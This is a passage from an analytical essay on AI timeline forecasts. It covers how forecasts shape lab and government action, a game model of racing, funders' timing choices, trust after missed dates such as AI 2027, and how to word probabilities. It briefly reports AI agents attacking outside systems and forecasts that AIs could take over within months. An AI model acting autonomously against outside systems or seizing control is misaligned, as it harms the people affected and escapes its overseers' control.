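*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed and promised evaluators similar access, and that Elon Musk endorsed the call. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already said that no lab could responsibly continue "at maximum speed for much longer" (Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thought that Amodei's plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. That is a reasonable worry about any safety rule a leading company proposes, but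 it isn't evidence of whether the rule would work.

The warnings had some effect. By November, outside evaluators had started work at Anthropic, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and the White House accord had recommended similar access across the industry. Amodei also proposed a law that would limit the speed of AI progress and prevent AI from fully taking over its own development.

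It is harder to tell whether anyone slowed down. OpenAI had announced in August that it would slow development of its Astra model, but its reason was cybersecurity, and the announcement came before Amodei's essay. On the day of the accord, OpenAI presented products that would let AI work more independently. A company loses much less by letting in an evaluator than by letting a competitor get ahead.

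### Acting on what future models will do

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly accelerates AI research, which the company meets if it either observes or expects that acceleration. In November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended S-1 (the document a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public) that it had met this threshold. It based this judgment on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had seen current models do.

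This is the clearest case of an institution applying a rule because of a forecast, though there was already evidence of acceleration. Five days earlier, METR had estimated from Anthropic's internal data that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The practical result is less clear, because a threshold matters only as much as the duties attached to it, and Anthropic writes both. When the company describes the future to investors, securities law gives it a reason to disclose dangers, but a forecast of very fast progress can raise its share price. Basu notes that an earlier version of the prospectus, which leaked in September, set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

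In September 2026, OpenAI announced in "Research acceleration" that it had achieved its goal of an automated research intern and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The target is partly a forecast, since OpenAI wouldn't choose a date it thought impossible, and partly a decision, since it directs people and computers towards meeting that date. It can also shorten other companies' timelines, because they now have to plan for a rival with an automated researcher in 2028.

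Pachocki's hope for voluntary slowdowns is in tension with OpenAI's public deadline. The two are compatible if OpenAI is willing to miss the deadline when its safety work falls behind, but missing it would be more embarrassing because it is public.

| Case | Belief about timing | Event | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| US local officials, 2023 | Not clear | Release of ChatGPT | More support for regulation in a survey |
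| White House, 2025 | No rapid take-off to AGI | GPT-5 disappointed people | No clear change |
| Burnham, November 2026 | A tipping point is near | Cyberattack on a ministry | Cabinet committee, plan for a G20 agreement |
| Trump, September to November 2026 | None stated | Safety failures, calls for a slowdown | Voluntary accord |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Agents could take over the internet in 6–12 months | OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems | Outside evaluators at Anthropic |
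| Anthropic, November 2026 | Future models will greatly speed up research | Measured acceleration | Declared its own threshold met |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Automated researcher by March 2028 | Reached its "intern" goal | Kept working towards the target |

The last two cases depend most on expectations, and both involve companies that can see their own unreleased models. Politicians have to rely on what those companies report or wait for something to go wrong in public.

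### How a short timeline can justify racing

A short timeline can also be a reason to speed up. If the first country to build very powerful AI gains a lasting advantage, and such AI is only a few years away, a country that slows down may lose to one that doesn't. Fisher and Severini point out that belief in transformative AI is enough to create this pressure. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge similarly predicted in 1993 that people would do anything to be the first to build superintelligent machines.

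Anthropic describes two scenarios for the United States and China in 2028 and argues that democracies must stay ahead, chiefly by not helping China catch up in computing power. Trump gives competition with China as his reason for opposing a slowdown in AI development. Amodei argued in January that if every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue.

A small model with invented numbers shows where the argument is strong and where it isn't. Let *c* be the chance of a catastrophe that hurts everyone, *w* the chance that our side gets powerful AI first, and *L* how bad it would be for the rival to get it first, on a scale where catastrophe counts as 1. The expected loss is

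*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *w*)*L*.

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if both sides are careful and 15% if either rushes. Each side has an even chance of winning if they behave alike, and a side that rushes alone wins 80% of the time. With *L* = 0.5, our side's expected losses are as follows.

| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| We are careful | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| We rush | 0.24 | 0.36 |

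Each side does better by rushing, whatever the other does, so both rush and end up worse off (0.36) than if both had been careful (0.29).

The timeline affects how much rushing helps. Gaining six months could decide who wins if powerful AI is three years away, but it hardly changes anyone's chances if powerful AI is thirty years away and the two countries have decades to negotiate. The conclusion also depends on *L*. If losing the race is less than about a third as bad as catastrophe, being careful is better as long as the rival is careful too.

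The usual reply is that countries should agree to slow down together. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China limit the power capacity of new data centers, on the grounds that AI needs huge amounts of extra computing to keep improving itself. The limit would be crude, but data centers that use gigawatts of electricity are hard to hide. In January, Amodei saw no way to enforce an agreement to stop. By September he wanted governments to attempt one, though he warned that it would be difficult to verify. The United States and China have since set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

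Another reply is that racers misjudge *L*, because winning wouldn't make them safe. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* notes that Amodei expects dangers from AI, including biological weapons, swarms of armed drones and a global dictatorship, but still thinks Anthropic must help the United States stay ahead of China. If AI is as hard to control as the British institute's letter suggests, it could be almost as dangerous in friendly hands as in hostile ones.

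Amodei proposes combining a slowdown with export controls on advanced chips. In the model, this keeps our chance of winning at 80% without rushing, which cuts the expected loss to about 0.15. It works only if the controls hold and the rival doesn't take more risks to compensate.

### What funders and researchers choose

Timelines can affect funders' and researchers' decisions more directly, since they often choose between work that would be useful next year and work that would be useful in ten years. Toby Ord set out the main considerations in a 2014 essay, *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk*. Work done long before a danger arrives may prove useless, because people can't yet see what the problem will look like. Amodei's remark about bacteria is an example. But some work is more valuable when done early. A field's direction is easier to change while the field is young,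 skills learned early are useful for longer, and people who join early can recruit others.

By Ord's reasoning, training people, building institutions and setting a direction are more useful when the danger is far off, and direct work on the AI systems is more useful when it is near. A funder who expects the danger soon would therefore pay experienced researchers to test current models, while one who expects it much later would endow professorships.

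The same constant-chance assumption can show when a grant for quick research is worth more than a grant for training. Suppose the research grant produces one unit of useful work after a year, the training grant produces two units after eight years, and neither is worth anything once AI has arrived. The figures below are the expected value of each grant.

| Grant | Median 5 years away | Median 35 years away | Equal chance of each |
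|---|---|---|---|
| Quick research | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Training | 0.66 | 1.71 | 1.18 |

If training produces *k* times as much work but takes *D* years longer, the two grants are equally good when the median is

*D* / log₂ *k*.

With *k* = 2 and *D* = 7, that is 7 years. Anyone with a later median should prefer training, even if they would call their timeline short.

The last column matters most for a funder who is unsure which timeline is right. A funder who gives each timeline an equal chance should still choose training, because it gains more under the long timeline than it loses under the short one. Ord's own distribution is wider than this. A funder who treats a median as certain can therefore choose badly.

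There are two good objections. The first is that if AI arrives soon, few people will have worked on its safety by then, so each person's contribution may count for more. In this example, work under the short timeline would have to be about three and a half times as valuable to reverse the result. The second is that AI may take over much of the research before the trainees finish. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in 2026 will finish three years after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher. The student could still be useful for checking its work or advising a government, but training someone to do research that AI can do cheaply would be a poor investment.

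The first few grants for a kind of work usually achieve the most, so funders as a group do better by supporting both work suited to short timelines and work suited to long ones, and moving some of the money as their timelines change. Individuals can't split their effort as easily, and their skills may matter more than their timelines when they choose what to work on.

### Policies that don't depend on the date

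If governments wait for experts to agree on when AGI will arrive, it may arrive before they act. Helen Toner testified to the US Senate in 2024 that people in policy discussions tended to treat AGI as science fiction or marketing, while engineers at the big AI companies were seriously trying to build it. She recommended measures that officials could support without settling who was right, including requiring developers to disclose more about high-stakes systems, funding research on how to measure what AI can do, developing independent audits, protecting whistleblowers and hiring more technical experts into government.

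These measures cost little compared with halting development, and most of them would be useful even if AI never got much better than it is now. They also help settle the disagreement, because a government that can test models will learn earlier whether short timelines are right.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach partly similar conclusions from a long timeline. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's transformative effects will take decades, because people and organizations adopt new technology slowly even when it improves quickly. Factories, for example, had to reorganize before they benefited from electricity. According to figures the paper cites, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

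He and Kapoor therefore want governments to make society more resilient, for example by supporting a free press and fair labor markets, and to help people adopt AI well. They oppose trying to keep powerful AI in a few hands because they think this concentrates power and makes the eventual shock more sudden.

Critics doubt that slow adoption offers much protection. Scott Alexander, in "AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology" (2025), replied that people were already using AI in serious professional work without waiting for their institutions to adapt. The events of 2026 give stronger grounds for doubt. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems before any customer had adopted the agents, and AI speeds up AI research inside the companies that build it, where few slow-moving institutions can hold it back. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that hospitals and law firms will adopt AI slowly.

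Despite this disagreement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology" in 2025 with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. They agreed that transparency, auditing and incident reporting are beneficial, and that governments need to be able to follow what AI companies are doing. Darren Jones, a former British minister, also supported acting despite disagreement about the danger. After Coxon's resignation, he noted that people were describing it as anything from the end of humanity to marketing hype, and called for an international treaty "either way".

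People with different timelines stop agreeing when measures require large sacrifices. A long pause would be a great waste if dangerous AI is forty years away, but it might be the only adequate response if it is two years away. Amodei considers export controls essential, while people who think that keeping AI scarce makes society more fragile consider them harmful. Someone with a short timeline could accept everything on Toner's list and still think it far too little.

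Triggers like those of Alaga and Schuett could extend the agreement, because a person who thinks no model will fail the tests before 2060 gives up little by promising to pause when one does. But testers may miss a dangerous ability, or find it too late to respond. Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research avoids part of this problem by including abilities that the company expects but has not yet observed, though this means people again have to agree about the future.

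## What missed and revised dates do to trust

Most people can't check an AI forecast themselves, so they have to decide how far to trust the forecaster. When a predicted date passes and nothing happens, they get some evidence of how reliable the forecaster is. How much this should change their trust depends on the probability the forecaster gave, and they will misjudge how much if they heard a different probability.

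### How much a miss should cost

Suppose 200 forecasters each give a different event a 50% chance of happening by some date. Half of the forecasters are reliable, and their events happen 50% of the time, while the events forecast by the unreliable half happen only 5% of the time. A listener who can't tell the two kinds apart starts with even odds that any given forecaster is reliable.

Of the 100 reliable forecasters, 50 will see their date pass without the event, and so will 95 of the unreliable ones. Reliable forecasters therefore account for 50 of the 145 misses, so after one miss the listener's belief that the forecaster is reliable should fall from 50% to 34%. If *p* is the forecast probability, belief after a miss is

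(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *p*) + 0.95).

A forecast of 10% gives 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.95), or 49%, and a forecast of 95% gives 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95), or 5%.

| Forecast the audience heard | Belief after a miss | Belief if the event happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49% | 67% |
| 50% | 34% | 91% |
| 95% | 5% | 95% |

The higher the probability a forecaster gave, the more trust they lose when the forecast misses, from almost none at 10% to nearly all at 95%. The danger for an honest forecaster is that the audience takes 50% as a promise. A miss then reduces trust to 5% when it should still be 34%.

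These numbers depend on the assumptions. If the event had a 30% chance even when the forecaster was unreliable, a missed forecast of 50% would reduce belief in the forecaster's reliability only to 42%. If instead only the starting odds change, to four to one in the forecaster's favor, perhaps because of a good record, the listener should still be at 68% after the same miss. Being wrong about the date is only weak evidence of being wrong about the danger.

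Forecasters can also move a date back without admitting error. The planner from the start had a median five years away, with the same chance of arrival every year. If a year passes and the planner learns only that AI hasn't arrived, the median is still five years away. The planner gave arrival in that year only a 13% chance, so one year without it is weak evidence against them, even if the new date looks like an excuse from outside. Five years without it are stronger evidence, because the planner gave arrival within that time a 50% chance.

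### False alarms about the weather

Weather services issue enough warnings for researchers to test whether people stop responding after too many false ones. The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter did this for American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They used a regression to compare places with different false-alarm ratios (the share of warnings that no tornado followed). Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal.

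That is a large effect, and earlier researchers had found little sign of one. The study can't show what people were thinking, though. A county's actual false alarm ratio predicts whether its residents act on a warning, but not how many false alarms they think they have had. This weakens the obvious explanation that people count the false alarms and lose faith. People also define a false alarm in very different ways, and they would surely do the same with a missed date for AGI.

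In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn report an experiment in which they controlled the false-alarm rate. Participants decided night after night whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they didn't and the roads froze. A computer advised them, and its false-alarm rate varied between groups. People made worse decisions when the rate was very high or very low. Reducing the rate slightly made no significant difference to whether they followed the advice. Giving them the probability of freezing made them more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

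This supports giving probabilities, but the participants learned the next "morning" whether each forecast was right and then tried again. Someone who hears that AGI will arrive by 2030 has to wait several years for one result, and by then may not remember who made the forecast.

### Climate forecasts with dates

Climate warnings that give a date are a closer match, because they concern a single catastrophe that nobody has seen before. David Rode and Paul Fischbeck's *Apocalypse Now?* (2021) covers 79 forecasts of climate catastrophe going back to about 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the dates had passed without the catastrophe. About 43% of the forecasts did not mention uncertainty.

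The 11 forecasts from before 2000 put the catastrophe 22 years away on average, and the 68 later ones 21 years away. Many old AI predictions cluster at a similar distance. Rode and Fischbeck also found that forecasts that mentioned uncertainty had a smaller presence online. The public was therefore most likely to see the forecasts that left uncertainty out, which would damage trust the most if they failed. Rode and Fischbeck didn't measure whether anyone trusted climate scientists less as a result.

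In their commentary *Why Setting a Climate Deadline Is Dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama and colleagues worried about the slogan that the world had 12 years left to act, which campaigners and politicians took from a 2018 report by the UN's climate panel. If such a deadline passes and life goes on, people may decide that the scientists raised a false alarm. They may also decide that it is too late to do anything, or turn to desperate measures such as reflecting sunlight away from the Earth.

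If someone forecasts AGI by 2027 and the year ends without it, there is more time to prepare than the forecaster feared. People who mistake the forecast for a deadline to act could wrongly conclude that it is too late.

### What *AI 2027* predicted

The best-known dated forecast about AI is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story in which companies automate coding early in 2027 and have superintelligence by the end of that year. In the ending Kokotajlo and his co-writers thought more likely, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. They warned in the PDF version, "Much of this is guesswork".

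Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had a record that gave readers some reason to start with better than even odds that his forecasts were reliable. In 2021, before ChatGPT, he wrote a story similar to AI 2027 about the years up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-writer Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that a reader who missed the date could take the 2021 story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

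When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and that of Eli Lifland, another co-writer, was 2031. The year in the title was their modal year, the single year they thought most likely, which can easily come before the median. In an invented example, a forecaster gives AGI a 15% chance of arriving before 2027, 22% in 2027, 16% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 37% after that. The most likely year is 2027 and the median falls in 2028, but there is a 63% chance that 2027 will end without AGI. If it does, a listener who began with 50% confidence in the forecaster and understood these odds should drop to 40%, while one who took 2027 as a near-certainty would drop to 5%.

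The choice of year in *AI 2027* was partly an accident. In Filan's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. His median was later by the time they finished, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have been a lot of work. Some people who share their worries wish they had changed the year anyway, because the public may dismiss everyone involved if 2027 passes quietly. The reply is that people need to hear about a serious danger that could come sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't. That justifies writing about 2027, but it is a weaker defense of putting the year in the title without a probability.

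Lifland says the title helped make readers focus on dates more than the team had expected. He thinks it moved many of them in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly, though some fixated on exactly 2027. *The New York Times* also emphasized the year when it published Douthat (2025), *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under the headline "The Forecast for 2027? Total A.I. Domination".

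### How the dates moved

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives a history of both men's median forecasts for AGI, which the group defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row below applies the shift of about a year and a half from the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

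| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, much more than the nine months that passed. Lifland's median moved from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025, partly because the team corrected problems that two critics, the blogger titotal and Peter Johnson, had found in its statistical model. A revision that comes from fixing mistakes should reduce trust in the model more than one that comes from new evidence, though it also shows that the team listened to its critics.

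In January 2026 the press noticed the later dates. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". *Inc* ran a headline saying he had predicted that AI would end humanity in 2027, but in his scenario that doesn't happen until 2030.

AI Futures Project complained that several outlets had implied the team was confident about 2027, and that some had compared the old modal year with a new median. That comparison, from a mode of 2027 to a median of December 2030, suggests a delay of about three and a half years. Comparing medians gives two and a half years, and comparing modes gives one or two, since Lifland put the new mode at around 2028 or 2029. Some articles also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo. The team accepted part of the blame because it hadn't displayed its old medians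 or new mode prominently.

A revised forecast thus became a failed one in the headlines nearly two years before the end of 2027.

### What has happened since

In February, the team's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The team revised this to about 75% in July, and by August AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%. Some predictions had failed. For example, China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. The biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind. The survey the team had chosen to measure this showed no increase, although the team thinks AI had become more prominent. By that measure, even professional AI forecasters seem to have overestimated how fast the public would react to AI.

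The dates then moved earlier again. In April the team cited faster progress in AI coding, and in August its timelines became slightly shorter. In November METR estimated the speed-up at Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from this estimate that AI's contribution to the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expect that in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI.

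They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027. According to a reader's comment under AI Futures Project's update, Kokotajlo's figure in August was 23%.

This makes a missed date more damaging. Under the assumptions above, if 2027 ends without such a system, someone who relied on the August figure should go from even odds to 45%. Someone who relied on the November range should end up between 41% and 27%, depending on which end they took. Other people have revised their forecasts too. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) raised the possibility of superintelligence "as soon as next year" with readers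 of the military news site Defense One. An uneventful 2027 could reduce trust in all of them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks people are changing their minds too quickly. METR's evidence is about how far AI has sped up AI research, and many people with long timelines already accept that AI may automate such research. They doubt that the resulting systems would soon be superhuman at everything else, because gathering data in other fields takes time, and METR's report doesn't address that. This is a good objection to the forecast for AI that matches experts at everything, but it hardly weakens the forecast for AI that does AI research.

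People may also argue about whether a miss counts. Since August, the team has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is reasonable, because otherwise the forecast would fail if governments heeded the warning and slowed AI down. But if companies slow down a little in 2027 and AGI doesn't arrive, the forecasters can blame the slowdown, skeptics can say AGI would never have arrived anyway, and the public will have no easy way to tell who is right.

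Anthropic's prediction of extremely powerful AI by early 2027 has a similar problem. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that it isn't clear how likely the company thought this was. Some of Anthropic's wording, such as "we expect", suggests a probability above 50%, while other wording doesn't. Readers have to guess the probability, and those who guess high will be the most disappointed if the prediction fails.

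### Whether a false alarm can be worth raising

It can be right to issue a warning that will probably prove false. Suppose a precaution costs $1 and would prevent a $20 loss. Taking it is worthwhile if the chance of the loss is above 5%. If the chance is 10%, nine in ten warnings will be false alarms, but acting on each one is still worthwhile because a $1 precaution prevents an average loss of $2.

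But a forecaster who keeps issuing such warnings can still lose the audience's trust. Ten warnings at 10% will all prove false about 35% of the time, even if every probability is right. Under the earlier assumptions, ten misses in a row should reduce belief in the forecaster from 50% to 37%, almost as much as a single miss at 50% would. Simmons and Sutter considered this sort of trade-off and concluded that the weather service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms.

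People also notice a forecaster's error more when a predicted date passes quietly than when AI does something years early, because those who thought it was far off have usually given no date to check. Most forecasters have recently expected too little progress, and Todd adds that readers would have done pretty well by assuming that what AI company heads promised in six months would take 6 to 18 months. An audience that remembers only the missed early dates would wrongly conclude that most forecasters expect too much.

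Revising a forecast in public may earn back some trust. AI Futures Project published its old numbers, graded its own predictions and moved its dates both earlier and later. Someone who only wanted attention would have had little reason to announce later dates. A forecaster who always pushes the date back just before it arrives deserves less credit, and readers can check a published history for that pattern.

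But most people will never look at the history and will only see headlines saying that AI would take over in 2027, then that it wouldn't, then that it might after all. Even some of the project's own readers are unimpressed. Under the August update, one dismissed the change in Kokotajlo's probability with "It was two coin tosses, it is still two coin tosses", and another saw little reason to change their mind while Kokotajlo and Lifland still disagreed.

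Powerful people seem to have kept listening to the group despite the revisions. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read *AI 2027*, and in July it gave prominent coverage to the group's next scenario, a plan for delaying superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee on September 30. But by then AI was advancing quickly and the heads of AI companies were issuing their own warnings, so this can't show whether powerful people would have kept listening if the group's forecasts had clearly failed.

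No published study appears to have measured whether people trust AI forecasters less after a missed or revised date. Menon and Zhang are unusually well placed to run one, because 2026, the earliest of the three dates in their experiment, is about to pass. They could survey the same people again in 2027 to see whether those who read the 2026 date trust AI experts less than those who read a date still in the future. Many would have forgotten the text, so the researchers would have to remind everyone which date they had read.

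## How to state a timeline forecast

When a predicted date passes, people judge the forecaster by the probability they thought they heard, so the wording matters almost as much as the forecast. Psychologists have compared different ways of stating times and probabilities, mostly in experiments about money, disease and the climate. Some measured how accurately people understood a statement, and others measured how much it worried them. The most alarming wording may give people a false idea of the risk.

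### A date or a delay

In December 2026, "AGI by the end of 2030" and "AGI within four years" are practically the same forecast, but people may react to them differently. *Four Score and Seven Years from Now* (Read, Frederick and colleagues, 2005) asked 90 students at the London School of Economics to choose between a smaller sum soon and a larger sum later, such as £370 in four months or £450 in thirteen. Students who saw calendar dates chose the larger, later sum 59% of the time, compared with 27% for those who saw the same delays in months. The gap was larger (65% against 22%) in another experiment with 60 students, two of whom really received the money.

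People seem to discount the future less when they think of it as a date. If they treat harm as they treat money, a disaster "in 2030" should matter more to them than one "in four years". Part of the reason may be that dates feel nearer. Bröder and Krauß (2026), in *Nailing Down the Perceptual Explanation of the Date/Delay Effect in Temporal Discounting*, had people compare periods such as "80 days" and "April 3". Dates felt about 17% nearer than equal delays in an experiment with 140 people, and 7% nearer in one with 80 people. The smaller figure is probably more reliable, because that experiment used a wider range of comparisons. Bröder and Krauß say other researchers have replicated the effect on money choices many times.

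The London Business School advice to state the time left rather than the date suggests the opposite. The money experiments covered gains, not threats, and Bröder and Krauß used periods of less than a year. It isn't clear which wording would make AGI seem more urgent, and none of these results shows which wording gives people a more accurate idea of the time left.

The practical solution is to give both the date and the delay. A delay saves readers from having to subtract, but "within four years" will mislead anyone who finds the article in 2028. When Read and colleagues showed students both, the students chose the later sum of money 21% of the time, close to the 19% for a delay alone and well below the 40% for a date alone. Adding the delay would therefore probably cancel whatever effect the date has by itself, but that isn't a problem for a forecaster who only wants to inform people.

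The word "by" is also ambiguous, because "by 2030" can mean before 2030 starts or before it ends. For the planner whose median was five years away, the chance of arrival is about 35% on the first reading and 43% on the second. Writing "by the end of 2030" removes the ambiguity.

### Days or years

*When a Day Means More than a Year* (Chandran and Menon, 2004) tested whether describing a danger in a shorter unit of time makes it seem greater. American undergraduates read that a significant number of people suffer from a health problem either "every day" or "every year", then estimated their own risk.

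| Health problem | Students | Own risk, after "every day" | Own risk, after "every year" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mononucleosis | 46 | 22% | 5% |
| Radiation from cell phones | 64 | 68% | 26% |
| Heart disease | 153, in eight groups | 56% | 42% |

Students who read "every day" were also more concerned about mononucleosis, scoring 2.9 out of 7 compared with 1.8. In the heart disease experiment, the effect reversed for students who instead read about people avoiding the disease. Those who read "every day" gave lower estimates of risk (34% compared with 42%).

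Chandran and Menon explain this with construal-level theory, arguing that describing the danger by the day makes it feel closer and more concrete. A simpler possible explanation is that the students made a sensible inference from a vague statement. If "a significant number" means the same number in both messages, the daily version describes 365 times as many victims.

Bonner and Newell (2008), in *How to make a risk seem riskier*, removed the vagueness by stating the number of deaths. Their 48 Australian students rated causes of death twice, a week apart, once with daily figures (100 cancer deaths a day) and once with yearly ones (36,500 a year). This time all eleven causes seemed riskier with yearly figures, and the average rating was 14.5 out of 25, compared with 13.2 for daily figures. People seem to react to the size of the number and pay too little attention to the time period or group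 size it refers to. Bonner and Newell cite an earlier study in which people rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 people out of 10,000 than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, even though the second rate is almost twice the first.

These findings about alarm concern how often something happens, not when it will first arrive, so they don't show whether "1,500 days" would sound more frightening than "four years". The word "days" might make AGI feel close, or the large number might make it feel far away. In Read and colleagues' first experiment, students made similar choices whether they saw weeks or months. Years are the sensible unit for AI timelines, since few forecasters can be more precise. Forecasters should also state probabilities in the same form throughout, so that readers don't think "35 in 1,000" is more likely than "one in three" because its numbers are larger.

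### Words or numbers

The UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gives fixed meanings to words such as "very unlikely" (a chance below 10%) and "very likely" (above 90%). Budescu, Por and colleagues asked people in 24 countries what probability the panel's sentences conveyed (*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*). They collected almost 11,000 valid responses in 17 languages (Budescu, 2016, *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*). In every sample, people took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended.

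People misread verbal probabilities by a wide margin. On average, they took "very unlikely" to mean 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is “Very Likely” That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 5% chance and another gives it 95%. If they say "very unlikely" and "very likely", and people hear 41% and 70%, their 90-point disagreement will sound like 29 points.

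People who read the number beside the word, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)", interpreted it much more accurately than the comparison group, who all had the panel's table of definitions. For the most extreme words, adding the number doubled the share of readings that agreed with those definitions. Budescu also recommends changing the definitions to match how people normally use the words. In the British and Australian samples, this would have raised the share of correct readings only from 26% to about 40%.

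This evidence is about how accurately readers understand a forecast, and a more accurate understanding can raise or lower their alarm. Readers will probably be less worried by "5%" than by "very unlikely", and more worried by "95%" than by "very likely". An AI forecaster should give the number in both cases. The evidence comes from climate reports, but it is the strongest of the findings on wording because the same pattern appeared in every country and language studied.

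### A single figure or a range

Forecasters sometimes hide their uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will lose them trust. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether it does in five experiments with 5,780 people. In one, people read that Britain had about 1,484,000 unemployed people. Some also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and others read that there was "some uncertainty" and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

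Van der Bles and colleagues then combined the four online experiments.

| Added to the figure | Trust in the number (d) | Trust in the source (d) |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| A vague statement of uncertainty | −0.55 | −0.21 |

A range thus made people trust the number slightly less, which is reasonable because the number was uncertain, but it didn't noticeably reduce their trust in the people who produced it. The vague statement reduced both kinds of trust more. In the fifth experiment, about 1,500 readers of the BBC News website saw an unemployment rate with or without a range, and the range affected neither kind of trust.

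People might react differently to uncertainty about the future than to uncertainty about a present fact such as unemployment. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, tested this in May 2020 with 2,309 people in Britain. Some read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day for the coming week, with or without a range of 371 to 1,081. Others read a figure for the previous week. The range had no significant effect on trust in the number or the source, and it didn't seem to matter whether the figure was a forecast. A larger experiment in 12 countries, on the share of older COVID-19 patients who needed hospital care, again found a slight loss of trust in the number and no significant loss of trust in the source.

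The evidence isn't entirely consistent. Kerr and colleagues cite another study in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range for future COVID-19 deaths. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which between a quarter and a half of people saw ranges as honest and competent, while 8–20% saw them as dishonest or incompetent.

AI forecasts are also far more uncertain than any of these figures. The top of the COVID-19 range was about three times the bottom, whereas Ord's 80% interval for transformative AI runs from 3 to 100 years. Van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling a range made only a small difference to trust, but "3 to 100 years" might make people think the forecaster knows nothing. Giving probabilities for several specific years conveys the same uncertainty with more information. A vague statement such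 as "nobody really knows, but it could be soon" resembles the wording that did worst in these experiments.

### Whether an alarming frame is honest

A campaigner could use these results to find ways to frighten people. Every forecast has to use some unit of time and some wording, so no frame is perfectly neutral. The campaigner might argue that if people underestimate the danger from AI, a frightening frame brings them closer to the truth.

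But the campaigner can't know what estimate people will end up with. In the mononucleosis experiment, changing one word moved the average estimate from 5% to 22%, although neither message gave the real rate or any evidence about it. At least one group must have been badly wrong. Bonner and Newell note that raising perceived risk can also do harm, for example when people avoid a vaccine that would have protected them because they overestimate its side effects.

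To check whether a wording is fair, a forecaster can ask readers what probability they took from it and compare that with the forecaster's own estimate. Choosing a wording that brings readers closer to that estimate is honest, even if it also worries them, but choosing one that takes them past it is deceptive, even if every word is true. Forecasters can also consider how they would explain the choice in public. It is easy to admit giving both the date and the delay to save readers from working it out, but hard to admit counting in days because it sounds scarier. This is an ethical argument, not an experimental finding, and it applies equally to a company that picks the most soothing wording for regulators.

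### Two messages from one survey

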